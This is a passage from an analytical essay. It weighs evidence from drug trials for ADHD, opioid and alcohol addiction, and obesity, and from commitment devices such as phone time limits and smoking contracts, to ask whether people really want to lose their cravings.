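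Feeling less real on the drug didn't always lead people to refuse it. Zach, aged 13, compared himself to the Nutty Professor, a film character who changes into a slimmer and more confident man. He felt like the professor without his tablets and like the confident man when he took them, and he didn't mind having both inside him.

About 8 per cent of the children said they didn't feel like themselves on medication. If Singh calculated that figure from all 151 children, the proportion among those who had taken stimulants must be higher. The children who felt this way said they had been too quiet or hadn't laughed. They treated the feeling as a side effect, and about a third of them had found, or hoped to find, another drug that would help them concentrate without changing their character.

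Adults can also influence what children say. Six of the nine-year-olds repeated their parents' view that the drug had transformed them. One ten-year-old wanted to keep taking the drug because the doctor had told him to, although he didn't know who his doctor was.

Many young people don't take their ADHD medication every day. *Seasonal trends in methylphenidate use* describes an American audit from 2006 and 2007 in which monthly ADHD prescriptions for under-17s fell by 22 to 29 per cent over the summer holidays, while those for adults did not change with the seasons. *Young Adults Struggle with Continuing Treatment for ADHD*, an article from the American ADHD organisation CHADD, mentions a study in which 60 per cent of young people skipped their medication on weekends or holidays and 48 per cent admitted taking it irregularly. One college student took it from Monday to Thursday, when he had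 classes.

Prescription counts don't show who decided on the break or why. Parents often choose it, and stimulants can reduce a child's appetite and disrupt sleep, so the break may be a rest from side effects. Singh's interviews are more informative. Adrian, aged 11, took no pills in the summer because he could ride his bike all day and didn't need to concentrate. He hadn't recovered and didn't object to what the drug did, but he wanted to be more attentive only at school.

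Myra, aged 13, was less comfortable with the trade-off. On medication she was calmer and people seemed to like being around her, but she was also depressed, and her friends got bored with her. She had stopped taking it for a while, and thought she might start again because she was failing maths. Her depression was a side effect, but the calm that bored her friends was much closer to the drug's intended effect.

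Older teenagers often stop taking ADHD medication altogether. *Why young people stop taking their attention deficit hyperactivity disorder medication* notes that more and more of them start again in early adulthood, which suggests that they stopped too soon. Some may have, but others may have been right that they could do without the drug at 16, and needed it again only when they took a job that required them to sit still.

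## Removing an unwanted craving

A man who asks a doctor to help him stop using heroin is asking to lose a desire. Yet most people who start one of the standard medicines for addiction stop taking it within a year or so, and many stop within weeks. Some may have found that they would rather keep the craving. But the medicines differ a good deal in how they affect desire and in how hard they are to start and to give up, so people can stop for many other reasons.

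### How the drugs act on desire

| Drug | Taken for | What it does | If the person gives in anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naltrexone | Heroin and other opioids; alcohol | Blocks the brain's opioid receptors | Opioids have almost no effect, and alcohol is less rewarding |
| Disulfiram | Alcohol | Stops the body breaking down a toxic product of alcohol | She flushes, vomits and feels ill |
| Methadone | Opioids | Activates the opioid receptors fully, but slowly and steadily | Tolerance weakens the effect of heroin |
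| Buprenorphine | Opioids | Activates the same receptors partially | It largely blocks other opioids |
| Varenicline | Nicotine | Partially activates nicotine receptors and keeps nicotine off them | The cigarette is less satisfying |

Disulfiram makes drinking unpleasant but doesn't reduce the craving, so it is more like the smoker's locked box. Naltrexone removes the reward from heroin, and the craving may then fade. In a Russian trial summarised in *2012 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*, patients on naltrexone injections reported a significantly larger fall in craving than patients on placebo injections. Methadone and buprenorphine are themselves opioids. They satisfy the need at a steady level, so the patient remains physically dependent but no longer has to hunt for the next dose. Varenicline partly satisfies the need and partly removes the reward, so the smoker has milder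 withdrawal and finds cigarettes disappointing.

Because of these differences, accepting one drug can be much better evidence of a second-order desire than accepting another. Frankfurt's willing addict would have no reason to take naltrexone, which would block the effects of his heroin, but he might gladly take methadone when heroin was scarce. An addict who accepts naltrexone probably wants to be free of heroin. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an addict has to get through withdrawal before starting naltrexone. Taking it with opioids still in the body brings on withdrawal at once.

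### A hundred people offered each opioid treatment

*Comparative effectiveness of extended-release naltrexone versus buprenorphine-naloxone* (Lee, Nunes and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial called X:BOT, which compared monthly naltrexone injections with a buprenorphine film that patients put under the tongue every day. The trial recruited 570 adults, mostly heroin users, from eight American inpatient opioid withdrawal units and randomly assigned them to one of the drugs for 24 weeks. *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder trials* describes an earlier trial, START, which randomly assigned patients at outpatient clinics to methadone or buprenorphine. The table gives the results per 100 people assigned to each drug.

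| Out of 100 people | Naltrexone injections (X:BOT) | Buprenorphine (X:BOT) | Buprenorphine (START) | Methadone (START) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first dose | 72 | 94 | — | — |
| Still in treatment at 24 weeks | 34 | 40 | 46 | 74 |
| Relapsed within 24 weeks | 65 | 57 | — | — |

Neither trial measured take-up, because every participant had agreed to accept whichever drug they were randomly assigned. Outside trials, take-up can be very low. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, cite a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of Americans with an alcohol use disorder received medication for it. They blame stigma, limited awareness and the small number of approved drugs, so most of those who went without medication have probably never turned down an offer of it.

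In X:BOT, 28 per cent of people assigned to naltrexone never had an injection. The proportion who started ranged from 52 per cent at a short-stay unit that weaned patients off opioids with methadone to 95 per cent at a long-stay programme that used no opioids. In Norway, where most patients went through withdrawal in hospital, 106 of 129 recent opioid users started the injections, according to *High induction rate onto extended-release naltrexone for people with opioid use disorder*. The variation between units probably reflects how well they get people through withdrawal more than how much their patients want to be rid of heroin, although patients who choose a long programme may be more determined than others.

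*Perspectives on extended-release naltrexone induction among patients living with HIV* reports interviews with 37 people whom another trial had assigned to naltrexone, 17 of whom never started. They feared withdrawal, worried about what the injection would do to them, or preferred other medicines. Some were also ambivalent or reluctant about giving up opioids, and only this last reason suggests a desire to keep the craving or the opioids themselves.

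People who prefer another medicine to naltrexone may just want a different way to reach the same goal. Preferences can also favour naltrexone. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons* describes a trial of 308 people who had been in prison, in which 43 per cent of those on naltrexone injections relapsed, compared with 64 per cent of those on usual treatment. Lee and colleagues note that these participants were not interested in opioid substitutes.

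Patients who started either X:BOT drug were about equally likely to stay on it. Of those who took a first dose, 47 per cent completed 24 weeks on naltrexone and 43 per cent on buprenorphine. This is a little surprising, because patients can stop naltrexone without withdrawal, whereas stopping buprenorphine is likely to cause it. But the naltrexone patients were a more select group, since they had already shown determination by getting through withdrawal.

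Naltrexone also comes as a daily tablet. A 2011 review of trials, which Lee and colleagues cite, did not find that the tablets were an effective treatment for opioid addiction in adults. The manufacturer developed the injection largely because people didn't keep taking the tablets. Both forms block the same receptors, so if patients stopped taking the tablets because they wanted heroin to work again, patients on the injection presumably want that too. But they have to decide whether to take the injection only once a month. A man on tablets who wants to be free of heroin on 29 days out of 30 can undo his treatment on the remaining day.

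Buprenorphine allows a similar comparison because it also comes as a monthly injection. Lee, Malone and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Treatment Retention of Adults With Opioid Addiction*, studied 52 people taking it in a New York jail. Eight weeks after release, those on monthly injections were more likely to still be in treatment than those on daily doses. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests that retention depends partly on how often a person has to choose, even when the drug is the same.

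### Do people who stop want the craving back?

The retention figures in X:BOT are a poor guide to what patients wanted, because a relapse ended the study medication. Patients who used heroin for seven days in a row had to stop taking the study's naltrexone, even if they still wanted it. The trial also counted a missing urine sample as positive, so patients who stopped coming were recorded as having relapsed. Four missed samples in a row accounted for 63 per cent of all relapses. As a result, the relapse and dropout figures measure almost the same thing. Of the 204 people who started naltrexone, 106 relapsed and 108 failed to complete treatment. For buprenorphine, the numbers were 150 and 155 out of 270.

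Recent records from ordinary treatment show even lower retention than the trials. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (2026) found that about 88 per cent of people who started either drug after an overdose stopped within a year. Half of the methadone patients had stopped by day 25, and half of the buprenorphine patients by day 16. More than a quarter of the whole group overdosed again within the year. People who stop treatment within weeks have had little time to experience life without the craving, so they can't be rejecting it from experience.

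*Buprenorphine discontinuation and utilization of psychosocial services* followed 11,704 American veterans and found that 80.5 per cent stopped buprenorphine at least once within 18 months, though some may have restarted it. The risk of stopping was 18 per cent lower after psychotherapy for addiction and 26 per cent higher after residential treatment, but patients who get these services probably differ in other ways.

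Retention has also fallen too quickly for a change in people's second-order desires to be a likely explanation. According to *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment* (2025), the median course of methadone fell from 193 days among people who started between 2014 and 2016 to 86 days among those who started between 2020 and 2022. The patients in each period were similar in age, background and other illnesses. A more plausible cause is fentanyl, which spread through the North American drug supply in those years and is so strong that an ordinary dose of methadone may not prevent withdrawal. In START, patients on higher doses stayed longer, although patients who stay also have more time to reach a high dose.

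Access also matters. American patients usually have to collect methadone from a licensed clinic, often daily at first, which is hard for anyone who has a job or lacks a car. Monico, Bambury and colleagues (2026), in *Retention in Telehealth-Delivered Buprenorphine Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder*, cite population studies in which patients who saw their doctors remotely stayed on treatment longer. Several of these researchers work for a company that provides remote treatment.

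Because of these factors, low retention understates how much patients want to lose the craving. Withdrawal can make retention overstate that desire. Methadone had by far the best retention in the table, but a patient may stay on it because stopping would make him sick, or because he likes having an opioid in his body. If we measured the desire to lose a craving by retention, we would conclude that it is strongest in patients taking the drug that does the most to satisfy the craving.

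Comparing a drug with a placebo avoids some of these problems. If patients disliked having their reward blocked, more of them should drop out when given naltrexone than when given a placebo. In the Russian trial, fewer did: 53 per cent of the naltrexone group completed 24 weeks, compared with 38 per cent of the placebo group. Russia prohibits methadone and similar treatments, so neither group could switch to an opioid substitute. Part of the gap probably arose because naltrexone makes relapse less likely and people who relapse tend to drop out. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people who stop taking naltrexone do so because they want heroin to feel good again.

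A patient who asks to reduce the dose gradually and then stops has more likely made a considered decision than one who misses two weeks of appointments. Most studies don't distinguish the two, but *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People* does, by checking whether the dose had fallen to a very low level before treatment ended. Even a careful taper doesn't show whether the patient wants the craving back, because he may think it has gone for good.

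### Semaglutide and the appetite for food

Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It reduces hunger, and many people who take it say that the thoughts about food that used to fill their day, often called "food noise", have gone quiet. This effect, as they describe it, is closer to simply removing a craving than anything the older addiction drugs do.

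*Real-world semaglutide in obesity cohort* (2026) followed 211 people who started semaglutide for obesity, and 103 of them stopped taking it within a year.

| Reason for stopping | People | Share of all who started |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight loss | 23 | 10.9% |
| Side effects | 22 | 10.4% |
| Lost contact with the clinic | 16 | 7.6% |
| Cost | 12 | 5.7% |
| Reached the weight they wanted | 11 | 5.2% |
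| Switched to another treatment | 10 | 4.7% |
| Personal reasons | 6 | 2.8% |
| Not specified | 3 | 1.4% |

The study has no category for people who missed their appetite or the pleasure of eating. They could be among the 25 who lost contact, gave personal reasons or gave no reason, in which case they made up at most 12 per cent of those who started. A few more may have reported nausea when their main reason was that they missed enjoying food. Most people who stopped seem not to have minded wanting less food, and the largest group wanted the drug to have a stronger effect.

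*Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists* reports a similar figure, with 41.1 per cent of British patients with type 2 diabetes stopping a GLP-1 drug within a year, most often in the first few months. Studies report why patients stop much less often than how many do. *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reviewed seven studies and found only two that gave patients' reasons, with side effects the most common. In the United States, limited insurance cover and shortages also make it harder to stay on the drugs, according to *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults*.

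The effect on appetite does not seem to last after people stop taking the drug. *Therapeutic potential of GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors in diabetic neuropathy* cites a meta-analysis in which people regained about 0.6 kg a month after stopping a GLP-1 drug, or 0.8 kg after stopping a newer, stronger one. After a little over a year they weighed no less than people who had never taken it. They regained weight faster than people who had finished a diet or exercise programme. Weight is only an indirect measure of appetite, since a smaller body also burns less energy, but regain this fast strongly suggests the hunger comes back.

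The 11 people who stopped at their target weight may therefore have misjudged the drug. They had treated the loss of appetite as a way to become thinner, and perhaps expected to stay thin without it. Someone who stops and becomes hungry again can compare the two states, as a child on stimulants can every evening when the drug wears off. If she then restarts and pays for the drug herself, her decision is better evidence of what she wants than her first prescription was. She may still want only the weight loss, though.

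### Drinking less without trying to

Doctors noticed that some patients on GLP-1 drugs also lost interest in alcohol. Hendershot and colleagues tested this in 48 adults with an alcohol use disorder, excluding anyone seeking treatment or actively trying to drink less. Half received low weekly doses of semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, for nine weeks, and half received a placebo. Before treatment and near its end, participants were offered their favourite drink in a laboratory. They could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and then had two hours to drink as they pleased, up to a safe limit.

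Participants on semaglutide drank less in the laboratory than those on placebo, although only 25 people provided complete data for this comparison. They also reported less craving each week and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. But they did not wait longer before starting to drink in the laboratory, and they drank on as many days as the placebo group. The drug seems to have helped them feel satisfied with less alcohol more than it removed their desire to start drinking.

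Semaglutide weakened the desire to drink in people who were not trying to weaken it. Patients normally take naltrexone or methadone because they already have a second-order desire to crave less. Here the first-order desire changed on its own, and the drinkers were not asked whether they were glad. No one left because of the treatment, which suggests that they didn't strongly object, but most of them were overweight and may have been happy to lose a few kilograms whatever happened to their drinking.

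In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) studied people who wanted help with their drinking. All 108 participants also had obesity, and all were offered cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment. Over 26 weeks, the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo. Craving, measured on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points on semaglutide and 6.1 on placebo.

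Nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group, so many participants could probably guess what they were taking, which may have influenced their answers. A blood marker of recent drinking fell in the semaglutide group, which gives some reassurance that they did drink less. The marker did not change on average in the placebo group, even though those participants also reported drinking much less, so they may have exaggerated their improvement.

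Six people left the semaglutide group and 14 left the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the six on semaglutide left because of side effects. Five of the 14 on placebo are listed as leaving because of a "semaglutide prescription", which presumably means that they had guessed they were on the placebo and went to get the real drug. These five seem to have left because they wanted the treatment, though a simple count of dropouts would suggest that they had rejected it. It is unclear whether they wanted to lose their craving for alcohol or to lose weight.

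The same research group had earlier tested exenatide, a weaker GLP-1 drug, in 127 people with an alcohol use disorder. Only 58 completed that trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, and exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole. The semaglutide trial also lasted 26 weeks, and 88 of 108 people completed it. People may stay longer on a drug that works, though the two trials recruited different patients.

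A trial of semaglutide tablets, published in July 2026, had mixed results. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, reports that the tablets did not reduce the main laboratory measure of craving or the average number of drinks per day. They did reduce everyday craving, heavy drinking days and the number of drinks people had when they drank. In Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption*, the researchers caution that the results may not apply to people who drink for relief instead of reward. For example, a man who drinks to quiet his anxiety might crave alcohol somewhat less but still be anxious.

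It is too early to say whether semaglutide would help the smoker. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, those on the drug cut down more than those on placebo, but Klausen and colleagues found no clear difference among 31 smokers.

### Electrodes and ultrasound

Surgeons have also tried to reduce addicts' cravings by putting deep brain stimulation (DBS) electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, but this requires brain surgery and a permanent implant. Focused ultrasound reaches the same region through the skull. At low intensity, it changes the activity of neurons without destroying them.

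The first study had four patients, all in treatment for opioid addiction. Each had a few minutes of sham ultrasound and then 20 minutes of real ultrasound. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* reports that craving in response to drug cues fell sharply in the two patients who received a higher dose, while the two who received a lower dose showed little immediate change. In a later study of eight people with severe opioid addiction, such craving fell by about 90 per cent. Seven of the eight were abstinent after 30 days and five after 90 days, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. Neither study had a separate sham group, and people who volunteer for an experimental brain treatment are likely to hope it works, so the true effect could be much smaller.

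In *Treatment of alcohol use disorder via magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound ablation surgery*, Wang, Paerhati and colleagues (2026) used high-intensity ultrasound to destroy tissue in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain of a 54-year-old man with a 30-year alcohol use disorder. His craving score fell from 6 to 0 and he stopped drinking. After three decades, he surely knew the craving he wanted to lose. But the nucleus accumbens also helps drive the pursuit of many other things, and if he finds that he cares less about some of them, doctors can't turn the treatment off to ask whether he still wants it.

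### Lowering sexual desire, by request or by court order

Some people want to lose a sexual desire because acting on it would harm others. *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 52 Swedish men with paedophilic disorder, a recurrent sexual attraction to children that causes distress or other harm. The men had sought help through a telephone helpline. Half received degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that cuts testosterone to the level of a castrated man within three days, and the other half received a placebo.

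After ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men on degarelix said they no longer felt attracted to minors, compared with three of the 26 on placebo. Before anyone knew who had received the drug, Landgren and colleagues asked the men whether they would like another injection to maintain the effects. In the degarelix group 15 said yes and nine said no, compared with nine yes and 17 no in the placebo group.

This is unusually direct evidence, because the men had lived with the change and were asked whether they wanted to keep it. But the group was small, and the nine men who wanted more placebo show that some will say yes out of hope. The men who declined degarelix had several reasons. Two cited its effects on their bodies, two cited its effects on their sexuality, and two felt that it had already worked. Degarelix lowers sexual desire in general, so a man who is glad to lose his attraction to children may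 still regret losing his attraction to his wife. The drug also has serious risks, and two of the men who took it went into hospital with increased suicidal thoughts.

Some jurisdictions in the United States, Asia and Europe impose similar drugs on sex offenders as part of a sentence, while other countries prohibit this. The drugs can work whether or not the man wants them to. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders* describes a study in which leuprolide, which also suppresses testosterone, reduced sexual desire in sex offenders within a month. When refusing would mean a longer time in prison, a man's consent mainly shows that he would rather be free, because he would give it whether or not he wanted to lose the desire. A better time to ask him is after his sentence ends, when he can stop the injections without being punished.

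## Restricting one's own future choices

Economists call an arrangement like the smoker's locked box a commitment device, something a person uses to restrict or penalise her own later choices. Disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, works similarly but needs a prescription, whereas anyone with a phone can install an app that blocks other apps. The usual explanation for why people want commitment devices is that their preferences change as a temptation gets closer.

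### Why people disagree with themselves a day later

Suppose an evening on social media gives a woman 6 units of pleasure tonight and takes away 8 tomorrow, when she is tired and behind with her work. She counts anything in the future at 0.6 of its value. How she values the evening therefore depends on when she considers it.

| When she decides | Pleasure | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the evening itself | 6 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 1.2, so she scrolls |
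| The day before | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | −1.2, so she would block it |

Present bias is this tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Ordinary impatience would not make her change her mind. If she multiplied the value of each outcome by 0.6 for every day of delay, the evening of scrolling would be worth 3.6 − 2.88, or 0.72, to her the day before, so she would plan to scroll and then do it.

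Economists call a person sophisticated if she foresees that she will change her mind, and naive if she doesn't. A sophisticated woman who stays up late on her phone would accept a block on it and might even pay for one. A naive woman with the same problem sees no use for a block, because she expects to go to bed early tomorrow. Refusing a commitment device like this is therefore poor evidence that someone has her desires under control.

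Someone who only partly foresees the problem can do worse than either. Suppose the woman believes that tomorrow evening she will count the following day at 0.7, but she will actually count it at 0.6. She expects to be tempted, because 6 − 0.7 × 8 is 0.4, so she agrees to pay a fine of 1 the day after if she scrolls. At 0.7 the fine would stop her, because 6 − 0.7 × 9 is −0.3. But at 0.6 the total is 6 − 0.6 × 9, or 0.6, so she scrolls and pays the fine as well.

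*When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment that may have gone wrong for this reason. People on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. They saved a good deal more on average, but 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

### Limits on social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied 1,933 American adults with Android phones. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the study's subject, and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

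A random 60 per cent of participants could use the app to set a daily time limit for any other app on their phone. Changes took effect only the next day, so participants couldn't raise a limit when tempted. When the time ran out, the limited app closed. Some participants could then extend their time at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Separately, a random quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use during one three-week period.

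Participants earned nothing by setting limits, but 89 per cent of those who had the tool set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the experiment, 78 per cent still had such a limit. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. The reduction would have been 53 minutes a day if people had kept to their limits, but they often gave themselves more time. They spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, where they were less likely to have set limits.

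On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, although about 42 per cent would not give up anything.

The high take-up is surprising, because only 23 per cent of participants had said beforehand that they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 34 per cent were not interested at all. The surveys probably explain much of the gap, because they asked people what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper with the same title, says that most major devices and platforms now offer time limits but that people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. So the 89 per cent is a good estimate of how many people will accept a limit when someone walks them through it, but not of how many will look for one themselves.

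The bonus had a larger effect than the limits. While it lasted, people used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, or 39 per cent less. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, in which using social media today makes people want to use it more tomorrow.

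Participants predicted these lasting effects quite well, but they hardly acted on the knowledge. Someone who knows that a habit is hard to break, and that she will soon be paid to break it, should start early. Those who knew the bonus was coming reduced their use beforehand by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly an eighth of the reduction the economists' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, so they seem to have been slightly naive about temptation.

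From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They start with the 22 minutes that the limits saved and assume that the limits removed the whole problem, which is cautious because people could often extend their time. They then add the effect of habit, because using social media less today would weaken the desire to use it tomorrow, and so on until use settled at a lower level.

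More than half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from a model of how habits build up and fade, and the experiment did not run long enough to measure the final level. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were spending more time on their phones. The 48 minutes is also an average. The model attributes less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

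### Contracts for smokers and drinkers

People lose very little if a phone limit fails. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a much harsher commitment with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed a contract with a local bank paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

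In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) offered a milder contract to cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, most of whom drank every day. The 229 men in the study visited an office each evening and took a breathalyser test. Under the sobriety incentive, a man received 120 rupees if he arrived sober and 60 if he did not. Some of the men could choose between this incentive and a fixed payment that did not depend on whether they were sober.

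| | Phone limits | Smoking contract | Sobriety incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving in | At most a wait or a closed app | The whole deposit, about $11 on average | 60 rupees ($1) a day |
| Take-up | 89% | 11% (83 of 781) | About half over a fixed 120 rupees; about a third over a fixed 150 |
| Effect | 16% less use of six apps | 3 to 6 points more likely to pass a surprise test after a year | 13 points more likely to arrive sober |

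The most striking of these results is that some men chose the sobriety incentive over a fixed 150 rupees, even though its only benefit to them was a stronger reason to stay sober. Compared with the fixed payment, they lost 30 rupees on every day they came sober and 90 on every day they came drunk, when their daily income was about 300.

Few other studies have found people so willing to pay. Schilbach lists one in which 59 per cent of American students chose to restrict their future options for a work task when this was free, but only 9 per cent did when it cost 25 cents. He suggests that the drivers were more willing to pay because they had been drinking for over a decade and knew their weakness well, and because they had already tried the incentive for three days. They were also giving up payments from the study, which may have felt less like a loss than giving up their own earnings.

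The Philippine smokers had to put their own money at risk, and for much longer. Of the smokers offered the contract, 73 per cent said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 18 per cent wanted to stop now, so the 11 per cent take-up is less disappointing than it looks. Take-up was higher when the bank offered to collect the deposits every week (12 per cent) than when smokers had to bring them in (4 per cent).

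Smokers who signed were more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke, which suggests some sophistication. They were also more optimistic, with 74 per cent predicting that they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. About two thirds of the signers failed, but they made about 7 deposits on average, against 21 for those who passed, so they lost less than the average deposit suggests. Some may have stopped paying in once they realised they would fail.

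It is unclear how much of the effect on smoking after a year came from the contract itself. In the largest wave of the experiment, 8.5 per cent of smokers who received no offer passed the surprise test, counting everyone who missed it as a smoker. Among those offered the contract, 18.4 per cent of signers passed, but so did 10.7 per cent of those who declined. Because only about one in ten signed, roughly two thirds of the difference between the groups comes from people who never had a contract. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. The difference could also be due to chance, since it was not quite statistically significant in that wave. Karlan was also president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

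In Chennai, the incentive made men drink later in the day, but they drank almost as much overall, like the smokers on aeroplanes who postpone the urge until they land. Yet being sober during the day seems to have changed other decisions. Men with the incentive saved over 50 per cent more money at the study office than men who received similar payments without it, although both groups earned about the same. Schilbach suggests that alcohol itself makes people more present-biased.

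The drivers who were drunk when they made their choice were less likely to choose the sobriety incentive. Alcohol may have changed what they wanted, as the electrical current may have done for some patients with brain electrodes. But the incentive already applied to most of these men when they chose, and it had not kept them sober, so they could have refused it for a sensible reason.

### Do people really want to be restricted?

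People might accept a commitment device because they misunderstand it or want to please whoever is offering it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this by offering gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too seldom and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. It is hard to see what self-control problem would make a person want both, so many of these people must have been confused, careless or polite.

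Allcott and colleagues reply that Carrera's participants made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas theirs set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. People who set the strictest limits also tended to score higher on a phone addiction questionnaire and to say they wanted to use their phones less. A different measure, how much people valued the bonus compared with a fixed payment, suggested that they expected even larger self-control problems. When asked to explain their choice between the two, 24 per cent said they wanted to give themselves a reason to use their phones less, even if it meant a smaller payment.

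This is good evidence that participants were not confused, because a person who had misunderstood a limit would soon notice when her phone closed Instagram. It is weaker evidence that they were not just being polite, because they knew that researchers were recording their phone use and could cooperate with little effort by keeping an easy limit for 12 weeks.

Politeness is a less likely explanation in Chennai, where choosing the incentive just to be polite would have cost some men a tenth of their income or more. The drivers answered questions to check that they understood the options, and their demand for the incentive did not fall when they chose again in later weeks. The smoking contract was a single decision, like Carrera's, but spot checks found that over 90 per cent of smokers could describe its main terms. If the desire to please had been strong, more than 11 per cent would presumably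 have signed.

The way a commitment device is offered can still considerably change how many people accept it. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* reports that 36.2 per cent of pupils signed up for a device when they had to opt in, and 52.9 per cent had one when they were enrolled unless they opted out. The device did not change their behaviour. At least some of the extra pupils in the second group probably had no strong preference.

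Even people who really want a commitment device may not be guarding against present bias. In the laboratory experiment in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. They often did, but the pattern of their choices fitted an attempt to increase their motivation better than it fitted a fear of weak willpower. A woman who sets a time limit on her phone might likewise be giving herself a goal, in which case she could want the limit even if she expected to stop on time without it.

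### Why people give up their limits

Strict limits work better than gentle ones while people keep them. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a review of digital self-control tools found that strong lockouts outperform notifications but that rigid restrictions often frustrate users. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025) reports a survey of 109 people in which 19.3 per cent were unwilling to use any app that limited their phone use, because they found such apps annoying or did not want to be restricted.

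A weaker commitment can therefore achieve more than a strict one. *Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) compared two savings accounts for schoolchildren in Uganda. One paid out only in vouchers for school expenses, and the other paid out in cash that was meant for school but could be spent on anything. The children saved more in the cash account.

A short delay can make a restriction both flexible and effective. In the worked example, the woman scrolls because the pleasure is immediate. If she has to wait long enough for the pleasure to count as future, its value falls from 6 to 3.6, and scrolling is no longer worth it. She can still open the app if she has a good enough reason. The length of wait needed depends on how quickly the temptation fades, and Allcott and colleagues describe the right length as an open question.

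The app one sec relies on this idea. When a user tries to open an app she has chosen to restrict, one sec makes her wait briefly and then asks whether she wants to continue. In a 2023 field experiment with 280 people, users gave up 36 per cent of their attempts at this point. Over six weeks, the number of times they opened the restricted apps fell by 57 per cent, so they must also have tried to open them less often.

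Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, followed one sec users for longer and also found that they made fewer attempts over time. But users slipped back into overuse during breaks from the app, and recovered quickly when they turned it on again. Grüning worked on both studies and, according to one sec, is part of the company's team. Participants in these studies had chosen to install the app, so the results may not apply to people less keen to change.

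Gentler tools seem to lose their effect sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tried to reduce screen time with built-in iPhone features that participants could easily switch off. Their old pattern of use began to return after a few days.

Retention is usually much lower for apps that people download on their own than for apps in experiments. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel et al., 2019) examined 93 popular Android apps for problems such as anxiety and low mood. In the median app, only 3.3 per cent of users were still opening it 30 days after installing it. The contrast with the 78 per cent who kept their phone limits is less striking given that participants in that experiment received $25 for completing the surveys and keeping the app installed. A phone limit also works without the user opening anything, whereas a mental health app helps only if she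 keeps using it.

A low figure like this is weak evidence of what users want to feel, because many people install a free app out of curiosity. An app that restricts its user also has the same weakness as naltrexone tablets, since she can stop using it whenever she is tempted. A user who deletes the app at midnight and reinstalls it the next morning shows the same change of preference that made her want it.

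### Does the desire fade?

A locked box keeps the smoker from her cigarettes, and it could also reduce her desire for them. If smoking strengthens the craving, a few months without cigarettes might weaken it enough that she no longer needs the box.

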